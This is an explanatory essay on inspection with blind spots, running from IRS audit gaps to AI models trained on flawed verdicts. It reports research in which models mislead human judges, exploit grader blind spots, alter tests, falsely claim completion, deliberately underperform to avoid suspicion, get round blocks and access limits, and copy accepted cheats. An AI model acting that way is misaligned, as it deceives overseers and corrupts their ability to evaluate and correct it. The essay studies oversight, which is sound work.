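### What random tax audits missed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of individual taxpayers to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Guyton and colleagues pooled 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of taxpayers in the top 1 per cent by reported income. The auditors assessed each taxpayer's whole individual return, using the taxpayer's records and reports from third parties such as employers. The study counts both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud as evasion.

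The auditors found that taxpayers had left out 4.0 per cent of true income overall. The rate was 4 to 5 per cent through most of the income distribution but fell sharply within the top 0.1 per cent, to 0.6 per cent in the top 0.01 per cent. If these figures were accurate, the people with the highest incomes would have been by far the most honest.

Other audits make this hard to believe. Between 2007 and 2013 the IRS audited about 17 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent each year outside the random programme, mostly people it suspected. The auditors recommended an extra 967 million dollars a year in tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would put evasion at 1.2 per cent of the tax the group owed, whereas the random audits implied less than 0.05 per cent. Guyton and colleagues allow that this gap alone might be due to chance in sampling. But if the other audits found no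 more than half of the group's evasion, the random audits should have implied a rate of at least twice 1.2 per cent, and the data rule that out with high confidence.

Offshore accounts offer a more direct test, because many owners later came forward. Guyton and colleagues matched tax returns to 50,020 participants in a voluntary disclosure programme. They also identified 31,752 people with US addresses who first filed the compulsory report on foreign accounts between 2009 and 2011 and disclosed an account in a tax haven. Earlier research had shown that most such first-time filers had been evading tax. Some people in these groups had been randomly audited before they disclosed anything.

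| Taxpayers who later disclosed | Random audits before disclosure | Audits that flagged the foreign account |
|---|---|---|
| First-time filers with US addresses and tax-haven accounts | 41 | fewer than 5 |
| All first-time filers | 187 | fewer than 5 |
| Participants in the disclosure programme | 98 | fewer than 5 |

The auditors therefore flagged at most about 10, 2 and 4 per cent of these groups. The groups of 41 and 98 are more informative, because the auditors had specifically examined whether their members reported foreign accounts.

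The samples are small and, as Guyton and colleagues point out, biased, because a taxpayer whose account an auditor found would have started to comply and so would not appear among the later disclosers. They therefore also examine the full sample of random audits. Nearly 7 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent appear on the two lists of likely evaders, which cover only some of the people who hid money offshore. Random audits found violations at a far lower rate, and the offshore income they uncovered was at most 0.01 per cent of true income in any income group.

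The other large gap concerned partnerships and S corporations (a type of company that pays no corporate income tax), whose profits go straight onto their owners' tax returns. These businesses provide less than 5 per cent of income for the bottom 90 per cent of taxpayers but about 45 per cent for the highest earners. The random audits found only 4.6 per cent of this income under-reported, compared with 36.7 per cent of income from businesses that people run in their own name. Auditors usually checked whether an owner had copied the right figure from the business's return and seldom opened its books.

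In a separate programme, the IRS audited 4,515 randomly chosen S corporation returns for the tax years 2003 and 2004, with large companies over-represented. Guyton and colleagues estimate from these audits that S corporations left out 19.5 per cent of their true net income.

These two failures have different causes. Auditors missed offshore evasion because they lacked information that the taxpayer's papers did not contain. With private businesses, procedures and budgets kept them from looking in the right place, though tracing income through a complex partnership also takes expertise. Neither is quite a case of an inspector misjudging work he can fully see. But the reason an auditor will find nothing makes no difference to someone deciding whether to evade.

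Guyton and colleagues stress that these are limits of the audit procedures of the time, not necessarily of random audits. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, add that most ordinary audits of individuals follow the same procedures, so random selection does not explain these limits. The S corporation audits support this view, since they were also random and found a great deal.

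### Did the highest earners simply comply more?

Low detected evasion at the top could also mean that there was little to detect. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2020), in *Tax Noncompliance and Measures of Income Inequality*, analysed random audits from the same programme for 2006 to 2014. They found that people with higher incomes were generally more likely to misreport and misreported larger amounts, but these amounts were small relative to their incomes. When they corrected incomes for what the auditors found, measured inequality fell slightly, with the top 1 per cent's share of total income dropping from 18.5 to 18.2 per cent. They acknowledge that the audits do not capture offshore accounts or some cash income.

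The audit record cannot show whether taxpayers are hiding income where examiners cannot find it, because honest taxpayers and well-hidden evaders both produce clean audits. The IRS corrects its totals for differences between examiners, using a method developed by the economist Feinstein. But that method assumes that the best examiners find everything, so it misses any offshore account that no examiner can detect.

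Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, attribute much of the disagreement to this correction. About two-thirds of estimated under-reporting is income that the random audits never observed. The economists Auten and Splinter spread this income across taxpayers in the same pattern as the under-reported income that auditors found, which in effect assumes that auditors detect under-reporting as well in the top 1 per cent as below it. According to Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter do not dispute that random audits under-detect evasion at the top, only how much of it there is. Reck is an author of the original study and both replies, so this is one side's account.

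The later disclosures make a strong case that audits missed evasion through offshore accounts. It is less clear how much they missed in the private businesses of the very richest. Even the S corporation audits found only about 5 per cent of income under-reported at large companies whose owners belonged to the top 0.1 per cent. Guyton and colleagues accept that these companies might really comply, but they also point to a scheme in which owners pay "insurance premiums" to an offshore insurer they own and deduct the payments from taxable income. For 2017 to 2020, 12,874 S corporation owners disclosed that they had taken part, and an internal IRS review judged most of the filings abusive. Almost all the high earners among them owned large companies, the group that had looked compliant in the audits. The filings come from more than a decade after the audits, so they cannot show what those auditors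 missed, but they make the 5 per cent figure less reassuring.

The amount of missed evasion is also uncertain. Based on the random audits, the top 1 per cent under-report 2.3 per cent of their true income. Adding estimates for offshore accounts and private businesses raises this to 9.2 per cent under Guyton and colleagues' preferred assumptions, and to between 5.6 and 14.9 per cent under others. At 5.6 per cent, the top 1 per cent would under-report at about the same rate as everyone else.

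### What exposed the evasion

The IRS found the offshore accounts by means other than auditing more tax returns. In 2008 it and the Justice Department began legal action against particular foreign banks, which turned over records of Americans' concealed accounts. From 2009, taxpayers could come forward, pay penalties and avoid criminal prosecution. A law that Congress passed in 2010 led to regular reports on foreign accounts from 2014 onwards. According to Guyton and colleagues, one of the most effective tools was a court order known as a John Doe summons. To get one, the IRS has to attest that the evasion is widespread and that the agency cannot detect it without the order.

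In the model, all of these measures raise the chance of detecting concealed evasion. Third-party information has the same effect on ordinary income. Employers report wages to the IRS, and random auditors found only 0.2 per cent of wages under-reported. This remedy depends on an outsider who knows the truth and can be made to disclose it.

Specialists can help where the records exist but are hard to follow. Guyton and colleagues cite an estimate that audits of complex partnerships bring in 20 dollars for every dollar spent on them, twice as much as audits of simple ones.

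The crackdown also exposed evasion from earlier years, and the prospect of such exposure can deter people. In the example above, suppose concealed shirking that escapes the check may still be discovered later, with the same loss of 100. If the superior checks every case, a 6 per cent chance of later discovery is enough to make concealment unprofitable. At a checking rate of 0.31, the chance must be about 12 per cent. This works only if the organisation keeps the records and can still penalise the person years later, which limited liability may prevent.

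### How a blind spot makes inspection predictable

The random-supervision result depends on employees not knowing when somebody is monitoring them. Calvo and Wellisz did not consider blind spots, but this condition seems to extend to them. A worker whose supervisor is always away on Fridays can shirk on Fridays. If the supervisor comes at random but never understands one of the worker's two ledgers, the worker can shirk on that ledger all week. He can't predict the visits, but he knows that shirking there won't cost him his pay, and his decision depends only on that. A blind spot the worker knows about therefore has the same effect as telling him when he won't be inspected, even if the visits are perfectly random.

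The firm model from the previous sections shows how much damage this does. Let h₁ be the hit rate on concealed shirking and k the cost of concealing it. An employee who works ends up with w(1 − pf) − g, and one who shirks and conceals it ends up with w(1 − ph₁) − k. He works only if

wp(h₁ − f) ≥ g − k,

and the earlier condition for open shirking has to hold as well. If concealment costs as much as the work itself (k = g), nobody gains by it as long as the inspector fails concealed shirking at least as often as good work. If it costs less and h₁ equals f, no wage is high enough.

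Between these extremes, the random-supervision result still holds, but it requires higher wages. Suppose, in keeping with the example's proportions, that g = 1 and k = 0.4, with no false alarms and hit rates of 0.8 for open shirking and 0.1 for concealed shirking. With n subordinates, the lowest wage that prevents open shirking is 1.25n, but preventing concealed shirking takes 6n. If the same blind spot exists at every level, adding layers is profitable only when each production worker brings in more than 24, instead of 5. At an output of 10 per worker, the firm could grow without limit under perfect inspectors. With the blind spot, an owner who gives up production to supervise one worker pays him 6 and keeps 4, less than the 10 he would bring in by producing himself.

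The comparison with announced checks is imperfect in two respects. First, when employees know the inspector's hours, longer hours at least get more work done, even if they are expensive, but they have no such effect inside a complete blind spot. Second, a blind spot may cover only part of the job, and it then threatens the rest only if employees can move their shirking into it. In the case of taxes, someone who lives on a salary cannot easily shift his evasion this way, because his employer reports his income, while the owner of a private business has more room to do so.

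The argument is also weaker if the employee is unsure what the inspector can detect. Suppose he thinks his concealment has a probability b of working, which would lower the hit rate from 0.8 to 0.1. He loses the 10 whether or not it works. At a checking rate of 0.31, he gains on average by concealing if b is above about 0.46, so he needs only a fairly rough idea of the blind spot. More checks do help against an employee who is only guessing, because b has to be above 0.93 if the superior checks every case.

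The inspected party can improve his guess with experience. If he starts at b = 0.5 and twice gets concealed bad work past a check that was certain to happen, he should raise b to about 0.95. He can learn the same thing from honest mistakes that pass. He may not need to know what the inspector misses if somebody else does. Guyton and colleagues reviewed 178 prosecuted offshore cases and found that in 78 per cent of them the owner held the assets through at least one intermediate structure, such as a shell company or trust. In another scheme, groups of investors claimed inflated deductions for giving up development rights on land, and some minority investors may not have known they were taking part. Training might likewise lead an AI system to exploit an evaluator's blind spot without the system ever estimating b.

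An organisation can assign inspectors at random so that employees don't know whose blind spot to exploit. Suppose ten inspectors each have a different blind spot. The average hit rate against a trick that works on one of them is then 0.73, and concealment stops being worthwhile at a checking rate of about 0.21, even though no inspector has improved. If all ten have the same blind spot, the hit rate stays at 0.1 and random assignment doesn't help.

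## What does an AI system learn from the verdicts of a fallible inspector?

An AI system in training can learn to make the mistakes its inspector misses without knowing which ones they are, whereas an employee who shirks in his inspector's blind spot has to know or guess where it is. The developer collects the system's answers to many tasks, an inspector passes or fails them, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make answers like the approved ones more likely. If the inspector tends to approve a certain kind of mistake, the system will make that mistake more often, even if it has no internal representation of the inspector.

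Deterrence works through anticipation, so the prospect of a check can affect behaviour even if the check never happens. In training, an AI system changes only in response to verdicts on answers the inspector actually checked, and it has no wage that could be raised to make up for his poor judgement. With enough verdicts, a training algorithm will follow even a weak signal, but it will follow a misleading one just as readily.

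### When more checking makes the work worse

Suppose an inspector passes 85 per cent of correct answers, 10 per cent of obvious errors and 90 per cent of persuasive errors. His false-alarm rate is 0.15, and his hit rate is 0.9 on obvious errors and 0.1 on persuasive ones. D, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is therefore 0.75 for obvious errors and −0.05 for persuasive ones.

At the start, 50 per cent of the system's answers are correct, 45 per cent are obvious errors and 5 per cent are persuasive errors. In each round, the inspector checks a fresh batch, and the developer retrains the system to reproduce the mix of answers that passed. Retraining multiplies each share by its pass rate and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Real algorithms change the shares in the same direction, but in smaller steps.

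| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious errors | Persuasive errors | Answers the inspector passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 82.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 78.9% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 0.1% | 10.6% | 85.4% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 0% | 15.0% | 85.8% |
| 40 | 50.4% | 0% | 49.6% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 0% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

The share of correct answers peaks after three rounds of checks. It then falls with each further round while the pass rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would think the system was still improving.

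A fairly small difference in the inspector's judgement changes the outcome. If the inspector passed 80 per cent of persuasive errors instead of 90, D against them would be 0.05, and more than 99 per cent of answers would be correct by the fortieth round.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same dependence on the sign of D for a widely used training algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question. If p is the share of bad answers, their basic equation is

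dp/dt = −η(D/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the verdicts. When D is positive, bad answers die out and errors in the verdicts only slow this down. When D is zero, training has no systematic effect, and when D is negative, bad answers take over. In their experiments, a small model with 3 billion parameters learned to write Python programs from verdicts into which the researchers had injected errors. Its accuracy on new problems rose or fell with the sign of D, as predicted.

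This equation gives all bad answers the same chance of passing, although Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift during training, as they do in the example. Testing the inspector on the system's first answers would give a hit rate of 0.82 and a D of 0.67. D then falls to −0.05 as obvious errors disappear, even though the inspector judges each kind of answer as before.

The equation also implies that training cannot amplify an answer the system never gives, so a blind spot in the inspector's judgment does no harm until the system happens to give an answer that falls within it.

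### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with human inspectors, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model stands in for human judges during training. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For question-answering, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on public ratings of chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

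Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes per answer and ten per program.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong work that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
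| Questions, public chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the rise. Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

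The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a participant wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correct verdicts instead, correctness improved and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed verdicts, rather than training itself, made the models more misleading.

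These models were small by today's standards, and their inspectors worked in a hurry. Later evidence is more mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) summarises two results on automatic inspectors. Plesner and colleagues found that random error rates of up to 15 per cent did little harm to training. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false passes could stall training or make it collapse, depending on which errors the inspector let through.

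Zhang's own experiment used existing errors in a public set of programming tasks. The original tests, about three per task, consistently accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained small models on 250 of these tasks, using either the original tests or a replacement set of about 105 per task as the inspector. After 400 training steps, the main model scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks with the stricter tests than with the original ones. The original tests had inflated its measured success during training by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the false passes were for code with real bugs. Yet false passes did not become more common over time in any of the three model families.

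A plausible reason is that a wrong program that always passes scores no higher than a correct one that always passes, so D between them is zero and training favours neither. The models in Wen and colleagues' study could gain more reward, because a better argument could persuade an inspector who would have rejected a worse one. Zhang's models also had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and were trained briefly, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

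### Models that take the inspector into account

The account so far applies even if the system has no information about its inspector. But some models reason about who will grade their work, which makes them more like the employees in the economic model.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated inspector that scores its output. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developer's intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training one copy on thousands of artificial memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty.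 They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

They applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capability that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a programming task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. On average across 14 evaluations, the grader's influence on trivial choices such as quotation mark style also grew during the run, while preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

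Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tasks by altering the tests. On one question of coding style, the grader's preference shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. The artificial documents never mentioned altering tests, so the cheating version seems to have learned something more general than how to alter them.

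The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and they do not describe the model OpenAI released. Learning from the documents also made both early copies break the promise much less often than the version they started from, perhaps because so much of the documents' text was about honesty. Still, the difference between the early and late versions is hard to explain unless the grader's influence grew.

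Deterrence is again a useful description for a model like the late version. That model was mostly honest when it expected the grader to reward honesty, so an inspector who can recognise dishonesty can deter it to some extent. But it has little reason to be honest when it expects the inspector to be fooled. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model that had obtained the correct answers without permission deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

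OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers related behaviour in a released model. It defines oversight gaming as acting on reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring in a way that undermines what an evaluation was supposed to measure. For example, a model might leave a planted shortcut alone because it has recognised the trap, and the result would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI had another model read Astra's written reasoning to look for oversight gaming in runs that the graders had judged to be good conduct. OpenAI also tracked all written reasoning about grading, whether or not the model acted on it. Astra showed more of these behaviours than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in some evaluations and fewer in others.

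OpenAI warns that this method cannot establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour. The method can also miss cases because Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. So a pass from Astra is harder to interpret than the same pass from a model with no information about tests.

### How a false pass spreads

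Verdicts can also influence AI systems that are not trained on them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (sessions in which a model works on a task with tools). Each programming problem had one visible test that required a wrong answer. The agents' instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An automatic inspector accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so it rejected every correct solution and accepted the cheats, giving it a D of −1.

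Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions, 94 per cent of those who saw a cheat that the inspector had accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated if they were told in one added sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

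Copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent when a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents who see an accepted cheat learn both that it is allowed and how to do it, and that rejecting the cheat removes only the permission. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 per cent if the same warning followed an acceptance.

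The calculations for the firm count each missed piece of bad work once. When agents build on each other's work, one miss can lead to many more, so a random check that finds it later undoes little of the damage. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect also seems to fade when the original conversation isn't carried over. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. However, developers often train new models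 on the work of earlier ones, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in such training data would have a lasting effect.

### Why the remaining errors are hard to find

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine how flawed verdicts would affect a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on AI safety. Much of this research consists of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much a laboratory test of a model's honesty reveals about its behaviour after release. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly the ones they are least likely to catch. Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises AI work for it more strongly.

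In the worked example, persuasive errors rise from 10 per cent of all errors to 99 per cent after three rounds, when the system is at its most accurate. Over the same period, the inspector's overall hit rate falls from 82 to 11 per cent. This does not depend on a negative D. If the inspector passes only 80 per cent of persuasive errors, they eventually disappear, but they still make up 98 per cent of the errors left after three rounds. A developer can therefore benefit from training on flawed verdicts while becoming much worse at finding the remaining errors.

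Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks as evidence that models already make such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely stated that it had completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. We can learn little about concentration from these rates, because they count only cheating that the developers detected. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

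Newer models do better on some tests of this kind. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a search, but with the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Since OpenAI knew that the tool was missing, better concealment cannot explain the improvement. On a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, the inspector has no such fact to check against, so a fall in detected errors could mean either better work or more persuasive mistakes.

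### Can good conduct carry over to work that nobody can judge?

A more hopeful possibility is that nobody has to judge the hardest work. A developer could train a system only on tasks where the verdicts are reliable and count on it to behave the same way on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns enough about what drives a model's behaviour to design better tests.

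Training a system on work the inspector can judge may also make it honest on work the inspector cannot judge, because the same system does both. A developer can train it on an enormous variety of judgeable tasks. Honest work succeeds on all of them, unlike any particular trick, which works only against an inspector with the matching weakness. If the verdicts are good, training also gives the system no reason to learn a separate way of behaving when nobody can judge it. Random supervision would then work even if the system had no fear of being caught, because whatever it learned on the checked cases would shape its behaviour on the rest.

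AI models can also outperform the models that teach them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which Bowkis and colleagues cite, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model roughly as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and the performance it would have reached by training on correct answers. Zhang's result is similarly encouraging because models trained with the weak tests did almost as well under the strict ones.

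OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra bear more directly on conduct. In one, a second model blocks an action as unsafe, and in another, the system runs into an access restriction. OpenAI built both tests after training Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. For the access restriction, the figures were 64 per cent for Sol and 19 per cent for Astra. A third test offered a forbidden shortcut during extremely difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks but had not built training tasks to match this one. Sol tried the shortcut 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

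These figures are good evidence that restraint can extend to unfamiliar situations, but weaker evidence that the training against cheating caused it, because the two models differ in many other ways. The restraint was also incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been accidentally left on. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher one. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

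A deeper objection is that an AI system can do well on every task the inspector can judge either by being honest or by working out what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues point out that the second strategy is also general and earns at least as much reward. Verdicts on these tasks cannot distinguish between the two strategies, because both lead to the same answers. The answers differ where the inspector's judgement fails, which is where the developer was counting on honesty to carry over.

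Bowkis and colleagues add that success on fuzzy tasks such as writing does not settle whether training carries over to work people cannot judge, since people can usually recognise good writing even if they cannot define it. They also distinguish several ways carry-over can fail. Doing well on the training task may not indicate doing well on the real one, the connection may hold in training but break after release, or performance may drop in new conditions.

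An experiment can look for such failures if the experimenter can judge the work but the inspector cannot. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, and finished research projects whose results the model has not seen. A developer could train a model on easy cases or on non-experts' verdicts, then have experts mark its answers to the hard cases. The model's ability would have failed to carry over if the recovered share of the performance gap fell to zero as the tasks became harder. Another sign of failure would be the pattern that Wen and colleagues found, in which non-experts approved more and more answers while the number of correct ones stayed the same.

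A model may be able to do the hard work properly and still not do it, so its conduct needs a different test. Developers could apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to the hard cases, training one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards honest reports of failure and another on documents in which it rewards apparent success. If only the first copy reported its failures, the model's honesty would depend on the grader, and the developer could not count on it where the grader is easily fooled. It would be encouraging if both copies reported their failures, though Højmark and colleagues caution that finding no difference may only mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

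## How well can experts judge the work of the strongest AI systems?

To find out whether honesty carries over to hard cases, a developer needs someone who can mark the answers, and for the hardest work that is usually a human expert. People who expect experts to keep up with AI often argue that judging work is generally easier than doing it. If this is true, an expert can supervise a system considerably more able than the expert is.

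### Is judging easier than doing?

Leike and colleagues built their scheme for recursive evaluation on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Leike defends this claim with a programming example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People overlook many of the bugs in a large code base, but confirming a suspected bug that another model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write even though a user can quickly see whether it works.

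Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Suppose a courier wants to know whether any route through 50 towns is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may take far too long, but anyone given one can check it by adding up the distances. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

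The analogy supports less than it seems to. A short route proves that one exists, but nobody knows of comparably quick evidence that none exists. Claiming that a program has a bug is like claiming that a short route exists. An inspector who passes a program is claiming that it has no bugs, which is harder to prove because it is like claiming that no short route exists.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so it can't show whether checking is easy in general. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. In his view, checking is especially hard when someone may have hidden a flaw, because the inspector has to rule out every place it could be.

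Defenders of the claim reply that an inspector doesn't have to judge every possible program, because he can send back any he can't assess and ask for a clearer one or a proof. For instance, nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a very large number is the product of exactly two primes, but it is easy once the person who chose the primes reveals them. The reply seems right where a plainly good version exists and the producer can supply it. Where no such version exists, an inspector who sends back everything he can't vouch for will also fail most of the good work, and his false-alarm rate will approach his hit rate.

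Leike and colleagues themselves noted an exception, which is that judging a bare yes or no is as hard as working out the answer. This matters a great deal for recursive evaluation, because an AI evaluator's verdict is often a bare pass or fail. They expected explanations to make judging the easier task again, since an explanation is usually easier to judge than to produce. But a system can also use an explanation to persuade. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made the models better at arguing for wrong answers.

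Much of this disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of task in mind. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no such criteria for success, though it may still be easy to judge.

Leike is right about crisp tasks that come with the evidence attached. Checking a program for a hidden security hole is also a crisp task, since the hole either exists or doesn't, but finding it can take a very long time. Wentworth is right about the effort that search takes, and Leike is right that a good hint would shorten it. On a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, a hint may not settle the question, because experts can look at the same suspected flaw and disagree about whether it is a flaw. When Anthropic set AI agents to work on alignment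 failures, it avoided this difficulty by choosing problems where an objective benchmark shows whether a fix works.

Experts have sometimes shared the same wrong answer to a fuzzy question for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Scientists usually correct such errors because somebody eventually runs the right experiment. Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers of very advanced AI may not get that chance, since releasing an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe before anyone notices the mistake.

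### Too little time or too little competence

An expert may miss a flaw because he has too little time to find it, or because he would not recognise it even with much more time. The two failures look the same in his records, but random supervision can help only when the problem is a lack of time.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks shortage of time is the more central problem. He says people too often picture an AI system whose actions no human could ever understand, and he finds it more useful to picture one that takes a great many actions, any one of which humans would eventually understand if they spent long enough on it. Researchers could then judge a few cases themselves, but slowly and at high cost. He compares this to searching for prompts that get around a model's safety training, which researchers can do, though each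 search takes them quite a while.

His argument depends on how capable the systems are. He expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than humans. He finds it very plausible that a company would miss a dangerous action by such a model if it spent only the budget for a single action on examining it, but implausible that the company would miss it after spending its whole budget. He accepts that this distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, which the company would miss however much it spent.

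If he is right, the developer has to decide how thorough each check should be. In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of work a week and experts have 100 hours to check them. As in the firm model, the incentive that checking creates is proportional to pD, where p is the share of work checked and D is the inspector's discriminating power.

| Time per check | D | Checks per week | pD |
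|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 0.1 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 10 hours | 0.8 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 40 hours | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.002 |

Ten hours per check is best here, even though it leaves 99 per cent of the work unchecked. This result depends strongly on how D grows with the time spent on each check. If a quarter of an hour were enough for a D of 0.1, 400 quick checks would create five times the incentive of ten thorough ones. A developer would therefore need the research Shlegeris calls for, on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it. If D stayed at zero in every row, the experts would lack competence, and no way of spending the 100 hours would help.

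For a human workforce, a pD of 0.008 would still be expensive, since the lowest wage that prevents shirking would be 125 times the cost of effort. In AI training, the value of ten reliable verdicts a week depends instead on how much the system learns from them. Shlegeris suggests that very capable models may learn more from each verdict. The best strategy might then be to collect far fewer verdicts than developers do now and spend much more on each. He also points out that a verdict can arrive too late to be useful, for instance when an AI agent has to wait for approval before it acts.

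Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers before its difficulty does, and their paper contains signs that this has begun. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output has grown while reviewers write fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work. By its definition, a human supervises, corrects and approves such work but doesn't have to understand it.

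Reviewers who are short of time may also become less competent. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, all of which a reviewer needs, and didn't make them significantly more efficient on average. A reviewer who has only ever skimmed AI-written code may therefore get less done in ten hours than the table assumes. This is one reason Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question the people responsible for AI work about what they approved.

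### What reviewers miss in human work

Experts also miss a great deal in each other's work, so a fair assessment of how well they judge AI work needs a baseline from human work. Medical journals have produced one by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many their reviewers found.

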